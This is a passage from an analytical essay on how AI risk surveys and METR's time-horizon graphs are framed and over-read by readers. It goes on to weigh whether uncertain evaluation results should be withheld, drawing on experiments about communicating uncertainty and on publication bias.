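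A survey with strong self-selection gives very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5 per cent. The wording and answer boxes also differed from those in the 2023 survey, and the event took place more than two years later, but a difference this large must be due in good part to who attended.

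Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Those people might predict that machine intelligence will arrive earlier, whatever they think of its dangers.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

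A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question whose substance stays the same. The largest one on record in this field comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger and colleagues asked people in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 per cent. In another version, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

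The respondents were a separate group from the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys, so the experiment does not show that AI researchers would react the same way. Grace leaves open whether people with a strong quantitative education would. As far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect. She also gives reasons for thinking that 5 per cent is not just a clumsy way of saying "almost never". Someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many AI researchers also answer 10 or 50 per cent, and it is hard to believe that they all mean tiny numbers.

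These are reasonable points about the researchers, but the experiment's main lesson still holds. Some people who answer "5 per cent" had no settled probability in mind before they were asked. There is no better reason to treat the lower figure as what they really thought, because Karger and colleagues changed both the unit and the examples, and a list of very rare events may lower answers just as a scale from 0 to 100 may raise them. Asking AI researchers the same question in both formats, with and without the examples, would show how much of this applies to them.

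AI Impacts varied the wording of its extinction question but always asked for a percentage, so its four similar medians don't show what another answer format would have produced.

### A forecast of other people's answers

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks the same experts about AI's progress. One question described scenarios for the state of AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that the world would resemble the rapid scenario.

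The institute had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of their fellow panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what has happened. This way, the organisers don't have to define exactly when a scenario has come true, because the panel will decide that later. The average answer was 23 per cent of panellists.

The two statements can differ widely. Suppose 100 panellists are all certain that 23 of them will choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and the other 77 will choose something slower. The average answer is 23 per cent, though nobody expects rapid progress to be the panel's main verdict. Now suppose each panellist sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. The average is again 23 per cent, but this time it is the probability that the panel will see rapid progress. Readers can't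 tell from the published average which case is closer to the truth.

After a critic who writes as titotal objected to the original wording, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The announcement now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It adds that the scenario need only match some of the listed claims, because panellists pick the closest description even if some details are wrong. The old wording had already spread by then. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, repeated the 23 per cent in December as the chance of the rapid scenario happening.

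The correction changed the sentence that explained the experts' answers but left the answers unchanged. No sampling error or bias was involved.

### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue against asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

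The survey team drew its sample from people who had papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited 99,516 of these 165,226 people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of those invited, 7,595 started it, which is the 7.6 per cent response rate the paper reports, and 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 of these responses, or 4.3 per cent of the people invited. About three quarters worked at universities or research organisations.

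The open question drew 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into draft categories. The team refined the list and coded the remaining answers by hand, giving each up to three of 51 codes. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4 per cent.

The figure is a sound answer to the question the team asked, but it is easy to read too much into it. No worry was named by more than about a tenth of respondents, and an even split across the 51 categories would give each about 2 per cent. The figure also depends on how the team divided the categories. Alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control, was a separate category, with 4.0 per cent. Advanced AI had 2.0 per cent and disempowerment 1.0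 per cent. Together with existential risk, these come to about 10 per cent, nearly the share for malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could be counted in several categories and some of these worries were about present-day systems.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges both points in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She says that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Her title nevertheless continues "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't support that answer, because it asked people for their greatest worry, and a researcher can be concerned about existential risk while worrying more about something else.

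O'Donovan and colleagues also acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, that respondents may have understood the terms differently, and that the survey was only in English. AI Impacts criticises the lower response rate, the exclusion of a fifth of the completed surveys and the lack of reported efforts to measure non-response bias. All three criticisms are fair, although response rates of 4 and 15 per cent both leave out most of the profession.

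AI Impacts' survey respondents show that probability and worry are different things. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 edition, 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. So people who put a considerable probability on disaster were still more worried, on the whole, about false information. This is reasonable, because AI fakes already exist, whereas two of the three versions of the extinction question set no time limit.

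In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and found the same pattern. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10 per cent or more, yet 37.9 per cent saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. With so few respondents, each of these figures could easily be off by nine or ten points.

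### What a median of 5 per cent supports

A median of 5 per cent means that at least half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or more. This refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, even if the respondents are poor forecasters, because the claim is only about what researchers believe. Grace gives refuting that claim as the main reason for publishing the survey.

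The median does not show that respondents agree. In the 2024 edition, a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. About three quarters gave at least 1 per cent, which is a large figure for a disaster of this kind, so *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* by Hanania goes a little too far in inferring from this spread that "the field can't agree on anything". But reporting the median as "scientists say there is a 5 per cent chance" implies a consensus that does not exist.

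The median is an odd estimate of the event's probability, even if every researcher's guess deserves some trust, because nothing makes the middle guess the best one. If a reader has no reason to believe one respondent over another and picks one at random to believe, the probability the reader should use is the mean of all the answers. In 2023 the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. Medians also need not total 100 per cent across a complete set of outcomes, as probabilities must. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey's first edition, reported medians of 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent for five long-run effects that cover every possibility, a total of 80. A later section discusses whether forecasters have a good record on comparable questions. Grace says that the forecasts are rough estimates and that acting on the exact numbers is often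 worse than analysing the issues more closely.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a broader event than headlines usually report: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts accepts that calling this "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents described other kinds of disaster in their comments, and nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent respondents would assign to everyone dying.

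Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" much more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. But one of the study's examples of a catastrophe is a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. This 10 per cent is therefore not comparable to the 10 per cent from AI Impacts, which refers to the end of humanity.

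A government also can't learn from a probability what researchers want done. AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current pace. Respondents agreed far more about safety research, with 72 per cent wanting more or much more of it.

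## How readers over-read a point estimate

Readers over-read a figure when they draw more precision, scope or agreement from it than the study supports. One way to tell is to assume the study is sound, accept all its stated limits, and ask whether the reader's claim follows. If it doesn't, the reader has over-read the study. A critic who thinks the study measured the wrong thing, or measured it badly, is disputing its validity, which more careful reading can't settle.

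METR's time-horizon graph is a good case for this test, because METR has written down much of what does not follow from it. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that optimists cite the graph as proof that machines will soon match skilled humans, while people who fear AI cite it as proof of approaching disaster. Some chief executives have also relied on it in changing strategy, because AI might one day replace whole departments. The graph is based on success rates on programming and AI research tasks, which do not establish any of these conclusions.

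### The range gets lost

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours and published the range alongside it, about two to twenty hours. Grace Huckins reported in MIT Technology Review that an Anthropic safety researcher responded by writing that he would change the direction of his research, and a colleague posted a joke about being scared. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph", although neither response proves a misreading, since someone who had considered the whole range might still have been alarmed.

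Readers can easily miss the range around a point estimate. Lee found the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, by moving the cursor over the model's dot on METR's page, so a screenshot can leave it out. METR's David Rein had to insist online that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Even writers who set out to correct misreadings can leave out a result's qualifications. Thompson (2026) opens *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* by saying that Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours. The opening leaves out the 50 per cent success rate and the interval. The article appeared two weeks after METR had corrected its fitting procedure, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours.

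### The number stays and the measure changes

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, but the most common misreading treats it as the time a machine can work. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, says METR tracked how long AI systems can work "before making mistakes", and that this "time it can stay on task" doubles about every seven months. A model also fails some tasks far shorter than its horizon, so it can make mistakes on those too.

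Other reports distort the estimate less. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report, says that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, although it later explains the 50 per cent criterion properly. Doubling the time horizon doesn't make an AI twice as useful. Kwa notes in METR's January note that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more work to repair. The New York Times article, despite its warnings, describes the horizon as the length of task an agent can complete "reliably". Kwa thinks some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more.

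Readers also extend the figure from software to work in general. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* reports that many people took the original paper to predict that within five years AI would do anything a person can do remotely in a month, which the paper does not predict. METR states on its results page that a two-hour horizon does not cover every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. When METR applied its method to tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of three to seven minutes on those tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

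### A median mistaken for agreement

Cases of people mistaking a median for agreement are harder to document, because a writer who says "AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent" may know better and be using shorthand. A confidence interval for the median doesn't prevent the mistake and may encourage it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the middle half of the answers to the extinction question ran from 1 to 25 per cent. But with nearly 1,500 answers, the interval for the median would run only from about 5 to 10 per cent, and a reader who mistook that for the spread of opinion would think researchers were almost unanimous.

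The New York Times reporter avoided this problem by printing a range. He asked METR's researchers for the probability that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves, would start in 2026, and their answers ran from less than 1 per cent to around 10 per cent. A median would have hidden this tenfold disagreement among colleagues who work from the same data.

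### Trends carried past the data

Extrapolating from the graph is legitimate, and METR's researchers were the first to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that within a decade AI agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks, and says this holds even if the measurements are off by a factor of 10. A factor of 10 is a little over three doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, an error of that size delays the forecast by about two years. In January 2026 Kwa still stood by the extrapolation that horizons would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. These forecasts concern software and research tasks and depend on the trend continuing.

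Over-reading starts when a forecaster drops one of those conditions. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis quote an early post claiming that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest" cognitive tasks of more than an hour. The post's author had generalised from software tasks to all cognitive work. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, generalises more carefully. He acknowledges that most valuable work is ill-defined and depends on context, and that current AI is very bad at it, but says the graph suggests "that's about to change". METR's original tasks were well defined and self-contained, so longer horizons on them can't by themselves show that AI will improve at such work. Most months-long human projects also require collaboration. Kwa points out that nobody has settled whether an AI with a three-year horizon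 would need a manager's feedback along the way.

METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. That month, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, compared people who extend the trend indefinitely to parents who expect a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. He also quoted a joke that horizons will reach 580 times the age of the universe. Getting there from 16 hours would take only about fifty doublings, or 17 years at four months each. The calculation shows how quickly an exponential trend reaches results that nobody believes, but it doesn't show when growth will slow.

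Some of the people closest to the measurements also extrapolate boldly. After METR found that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes "naively" when quoting her, and also reports her view that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Leaving out "naively" would turn a conditional calculation into a prediction.

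### Complaints about the graph itself

Marcus and Davis praise the technical paper for its caveats but accuse METR of dropping them in its blog and posts, which would mean the publisher over-read its own result. That charge is too strong for the blog. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that current systems can't reliably handle even low-skilled remote assistance, and that it is unclear how the trend corresponds to real-world impact. The criticism has more force against the blog post's title, which refers to "Long Tasks", while the paper's title now includes "Software".

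They also question the estimate's validity. They call GPT-4's four-minute horizon arbitrary, because one reasonable collection of word-counting and question-answering tasks might put its 50 per cent point at 30 seconds and another at 20 minutes. Lewis (2026) extends the objection in *General capability*, arguing that calling a model a "big leap" requires a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has one.

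METR's results partly support this, since the horizon changes greatly from one kind of task to another. METR also found similar exponential trends in other domains, which is a reason to use the graph for rates of change rather than for what one model can do. A reader commenting on Witkin's essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, recalls Marcus predicting that the pattern would not extend beyond software, and cites those trends as evidence against that prediction. Witkin replies that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, because annotators guessed many of the task times and AI companies train their models heavily for all of the benchmarks. Several agreeing trends may therefore be little more evidence than one.

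Witkin also argues that METR's main finding should have been its result on messier tasks. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 factors that distinguish real work from tidy tests. On the messier half, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Witkin thinks the graph would have had far less impact if METR had led with this. This is a dispute about which tasks matter, and someone who had read all of METR's paper could take either side.

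### The benchmark and the office

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the benchmark with data from Google and OpenAI on how often AI succeeds at tasks their employees actually assign. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

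Part of the gap arises because METR uses outsiders' times, and Naam acknowledges that specialists may be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Naam also uses 80 per cent reliability, which gives a shorter task length than the more familiar 50 per cent. In OpenAI's raw figures, the 50 per cent point is near three hours, about 11 times Naam's 16 minutes. The ratio is much the same for Opus 4.5 on METR's curve, which suggests that requiring more reliability shortens task length by about the same factor in office work as on the benchmark.

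Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its agents' improvement over the year may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. The improvement is overstated if researchers have learned to give agents only suitable work, and understated if they now trust agents with harder problems.

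Naam accepts that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark. His evidence counts against people who apply the figure to ordinary research work, and against forecasts that assume it applies there. As he says, even a fixed hundredfold gap amounts to only about seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since the 80 per cent length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Five months of one company's data, produced with a method that OpenAI updated in November, are weak evidence of a growth rate. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the difference between real tasks and METR's suite.

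### Throwing the figure away

The opposite error is to treat an uncertain figure as uninformative. Coast FM's report ends its discussion of Opus 4.6 by saying that AI progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". The interval does allow for a pause, because its lower end, 5 hours, is slightly below the previous leader's estimate, which was half that of Opus 4.6. But "just as easily" means equal odds, which a wide interval doesn't imply. The other models' results also weakly favoured acceleration.

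Witkin goes further in the exchange on Transformer, saying that "the proper update is zero", meaning that nobody should change their beliefs because of the graph. He then concedes that it could convince someone who doubted that AI was improving at software at all, so his claim depends partly on most people already knowing that it was. He has a real argument that errors in the long tasks may distort the trend in the speed of improvement. But an update of zero is hard to defend when refits keep the doubling time near four months and only large errors would change it much.

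Sceptics over-read figures too. The Star describes a randomised trial by METR in which developers thought AI tools made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools actually made them 19 per cent slower. Critics took this as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype, although the trial covered particular tools at a particular time. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that AI tools were by then probably making developers about 20 per cent faster.

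### What experiments show about readers

The cases above show that people misread figures, but not how often or what would help. Experiments on other subjects give part of the answer. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, either with no indication of uncertainty, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

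These experiments weaken the argument that printing a range makes evaluators less credible, and they favour a numerical range such as "5 to 66 hours" over a verbal caveat such as "extremely noisy". But they mainly measured trust and perceived uncertainty, and a reader may trust a range and still base every decision on the figure in the middle. Ranges for official statistics such as the unemployment rate are also usually narrow, and people may react differently to a range whose upper end is 13 times its lower end.

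Forecasts given as probabilities cause a different problem. If polls put a candidate at 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, her chance of winning is about 84 per cent. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed more than 4,000 American adults a hypothetical race as a projected vote share, a probability of winning or both. Probabilities made people more certain of the result, and some mistook them for shares of the vote. The misreading of the Forecasting Research Institute's 23 per cent, which took a share of panellists for the chance of an event, also confused the two. In a second experiment, a game in which voting cost money, participants voted less when the probabilities showed one side far ahead, while projected vote shares had no detectable effect. An election game can't show whether a high published probability of disaster makes people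 more or less willing to act against it.

The type of interval also matters. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Findings* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about an average, with prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. By analogy, a narrow confidence interval around a benchmark score could make a model look more consistent across tasks than it is, and one around a survey median could make experts seem to agree more than they do.

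The logarithmic axis of METR's best-known chart may mislead readers too. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans the same COVID-19 death figures on either a logarithmic or a linear scale (*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*). About 41 per cent of the logarithmic group answered a basic question about the graph correctly, compared with 84 per cent of the linear group. Most people who argue over METR's chart are probably more used to such scales than that sample was, but newspaper readers who see it in passing may not be.

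None of these four studies used AI figures or tested the most common misreading of METR's graph, which is to take the hours as the time the model works rather than the time the task takes a person. Giving a range of 2 to 20 hours doesn't correct that mistake. A direct test would show some readers "a time horizon of five hours" and others "a 50 per cent chance of completing a software task that takes a person five hours", each with and without the interval, and ask both groups what they would let the model do unsupervised.

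## Arguments for and against restricting publication

People who want to keep uncertain AI figures from the public usually start from the misreadings. A blogger turns a share of panellists into the chance of an event, an investor turns a 50 per cent success rate into reliable work, and it is tempting to conclude that everyone would have been better off without the number. That conclusion depends on four claims:

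1. Readers will over-read the figure.
2. The over-reading will do more harm than silence.
3. No wording or format will prevent it.
4. Whoever withholds the figure will do so fairly.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent.

### The argument from misreading

There is good evidence that readers read too much into AI figures, but they do the same with figures that nobody proposes to withhold. British unemployment fell by an estimated 119,000 in early 2019 compared with a year earlier. Van der Bles and colleagues note that the 95 per cent interval was plus or minus 96,000, so the true fall could have been as small as 23,000 or as large as 215,000. News reports normally print only the single figure. If the risk of over-reading justified withholding figures, governments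 would have to stop publishing employment statistics.

A defender of restriction can answer that statisticians soon publish new employment figures, which make a freak result easier to recognize. This is a fair point about surveys, because expert estimates of catastrophe get no such correction. It is weaker for capability evaluations, since evaluators test new models constantly and METR has corrected its own published time horizons.

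Whether it is worse to withhold an uncertain figure or to have people read too much into it depends on what they would believe without it. They would still form opinions from company announcements, films and their own experience with chatbots. Suppose a company finds weak signs that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen. It tells the regulator, and both keep the result private because it is so uncertain. Legislators who vote that week on whether to require a safeguard do not know about the result.

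Before the test, a well-informed person would have put the probability that the model was dangerous at 2 per cent. The result is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, which raises the probability to about 6 per cent. Suppose the disaster would cost 100 units, and a safeguard that prevents it entirely would cost 3. Legislators who have not seen the result still believe 2 per cent, so they expect to lose only 2 units without the safeguard and vote it down. The company and the regulator have seen the result, and on their evidence the expected loss is 5.8 units, nearly twice the cost of the safeguard. The result was too weak to show that the model was dangerous, but it was strong enough to change which vote was right.

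In the example, legislators might also over-read the published findings and panic into a measure that costs 20 units and protects no better than the cheap one. Publication then costs 3 units if they stay calm and 20 if they panic, compared with 5.8 for silence. Silence is better only if the chance of panic is above about one in six. A more expensive panic measure or a smaller disaster would lower that threshold, so the claim about harm is reasonable in some cases. But nobody has measured how often legislators panic, and they can repeal an excessive law more easily than they can undo an epidemic.

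Withholding results does more harm when several parties do it. If three companies each hold an independent result of this strength about the same kind of model, the probability of danger is more than a third. Each company can truthfully say that its own evidence is weak, but if none of them publishes, nobody can combine the three results. The regulator could brief legislators in confidence, which would inform the vote and avoid the headlines, but outsiders could not check the briefing. In 2025 Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* warned that a model able to produce bioweapons could go on sale without politicians knowing.

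The claim that no wording or format helps is false, but some evidence supports it. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, readers saw a numerical range that was half as wide as the real one, the same width, or twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. Adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect. Readers seem to learn from a range that a figure is uncertain, but not how uncertain, so someone who sees "5 to 66 hours" may be no more cautious than someone who sees "11 to 13 hours".

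That is the best evidence for the claim, but the ranges in that experiment were all fairly narrow. Readers in another experiment saw a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The upper end is nearly 13 times the lower, about the same ratio as in METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number hardly changed.

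Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested the idea on 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in its source. Saying only that the figure was uncertain lowered both. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found the same small effect of a range on trust when the figures were projections, which are more relevant to expert surveys. However, Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

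Average responses to a range can hide groups of readers who react badly to it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which between 8 and 20 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence, though more took it as a sign of honesty or competence. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust, while better-educated women wanted it included. Ranges may therefore be most useful to the people who were least likely to misread the figure.

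Other formats may work better than intervals. A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as a small number of stacked dots, each representing an equal share of the probability, so readers can estimate chances by counting dots. For the election candidate with an 84 per cent chance of winning, about 17 dots out of 20 would lie on the winning side. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several experiments in which people drew better conclusions from such plots than from intervals. Showing the spread of individual outcomes can also correct readers' mistakes about the subject being studied. In *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022), readers who saw how much people within a group varied were less inclined to attribute differences between groups to personal characteristics. A chart of every answer to an expert survey might similarly stop readers from mistaking a median for a consensus.

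A defender of restriction can still object that publishers do not control copies of their work, and that a screenshot can leave out the interval. Publishers could respond by reporting only the range, such as "between 5 and 66 hours", so that nobody can crop it to show only the point estimate of 12. In the unemployment experiment, this format conveyed uncertainty but reduced trust in the number, while a range printed beside a point estimate did not reduce trust. Reporting only the range is therefore an option for evaluators who care more about preventing over-reading than about being trusted.

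Whoever decides what to withhold may not be impartial. A developer allowed to withhold whatever the public would misread will probably worry most about misreadings that hurt its business. Government institutes have nothing to sell, but they need developers' cooperation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that sharing some evaluation results unilaterally, even after a model's release, could harm an institute's relationship with developers.

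*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure that would rely less on good character. For each restriction, a committee would sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how much harm to expect, whether redaction would be enough, what level of disclosure applies and when to reconsider. A public log would record the restriction and its signatories, and outsiders could contest the decision. The paper warns that without such a procedure, exceptions for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity".

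This is the best available answer to doubts about fairness, but it works poorly for misreading. The form's first question is who could misuse the material, and people who read too much into a figure are not misusing it. The committee would have to name the public as the threat and estimate how badly people would misunderstand the figure, without data on how often they do. Companies and officials could justify almost any restriction that way, since almost any figure can be misread.

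### The cost of publishing only certain results

A milder proposal would let evaluators publish only results that are reasonably certain. This would bias the published record, even if every published study were honest.

Suppose that the true effect of some change to a model is 1.0 on a scale of improvement, and that each study estimates it with a standard error of 0.5. By the usual convention, an estimate counts as statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.98. (An estimate below −0.98 would also qualify, but it almost never occurs.) If only estimates above 0.98 appear, their average is

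1.0 + 0.5 × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (0.98 − 1.0) / 0.5 = −0.04

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a. The height is 0.399 and the area to the right of a is 0.516, so the published average is 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.399 / 0.516), or about 1.39. This is 39 per cent too large, and 48 per cent of studies are never published.

The distortion is worse for smaller effects:

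| True effect | Share of studies published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | 98% | 2.03 |

A reader who saw only the published averages could hardly tell an effect of zero from an effect of 1.0. Printing a confidence interval with each study would not help much, because the problem is the studies that were not published.

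Applied to AI, such a rule would hide weak signs of danger and exaggerate those that passed the threshold. A rule against publishing estimates with wide intervals would instead have left the public with figures only for older models, because METR's intervals were widest for the strongest models, which the public most needed to know about.

Selective publication can skew the evidence even without a legal restriction, as a comparison from psychology shows. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 conventional papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the conventional papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

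Scheel and colleagues call it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose the new format for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat findings they already doubt, so 44 per cent is not necessarily the rate at which psychologists are right. But 96 per cent is hard to explain without some selection. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies have notoriously low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. If every study in a field had the 52 per cent power of the worked example, the field would find support for only about half its hypotheses even if all of them were true.

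*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, applies the comparison to AI. It separates negative results, which answer a question with sound evidence, from invalid results, whose method is too poor to answer it. The essay recommends that evaluators publish inconclusive results labelled as such, after rerunning the test if they suspect a fault in it. Soundness of method is a better basis than certainty for deciding what to publish, because an evaluator can judge a method before knowing the result. The essay also cites a 2024 review of papers claiming that machine learning had beaten conventional methods on certain equations from fluid mechanics. The review found that 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines.

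### Other reasons for withholding

Some arguments for restricting publication do not depend on the risk that readers will misread the findings. Each applies to a different kind of information, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

The case for restricting publication is clearest for details that help misuse. METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* that publishing its full methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Evaluators can usually remove such details and still publish the finding. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how easily public posts can influence the sources that AI search engines cite, publishes its measurements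 but withholds the templates for generating such posts. It argues that manipulators can already buy that know-how, while defenders and policymakers need the numbers to judge how serious the problem is.

Some evaluation results are themselves sensitive. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an AI industry consortium, measures how well systems resist attempts to get round their safeguards. It gives each system an overall grade but withholds the results for each category of hazard, because they could show an offender which system to use. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. Child-safety experts advised that publishing each system's results for one category would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish these in future releases, but it accepted a member's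 condition that results this sensitive should appear only with margins of error.

Anthropic's reason for its redactions in METR's November 2026 report was that the evidence could help rivals build faster. This argument supports a narrower restriction than companies might like. A description of how a laboratory speeds up its own research could help competitors decide where to put their effort, but the argument hardly applies to the score of a released model, because competitors can run the test themselves.

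Knowing how capable a rival is can also change behaviour, even without technical details. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a race in which competitors can cut corners on safety to go faster. They compare races in which nobody knows how capable anyone is, each competitor knows only its own capability, or everyone knows everyone's. The effect of this knowledge depends on how "decisive" the race is, which ranges from zero, where all competitors are equally likely to win whatever they do, to high levels, where the most capable almost always wins.

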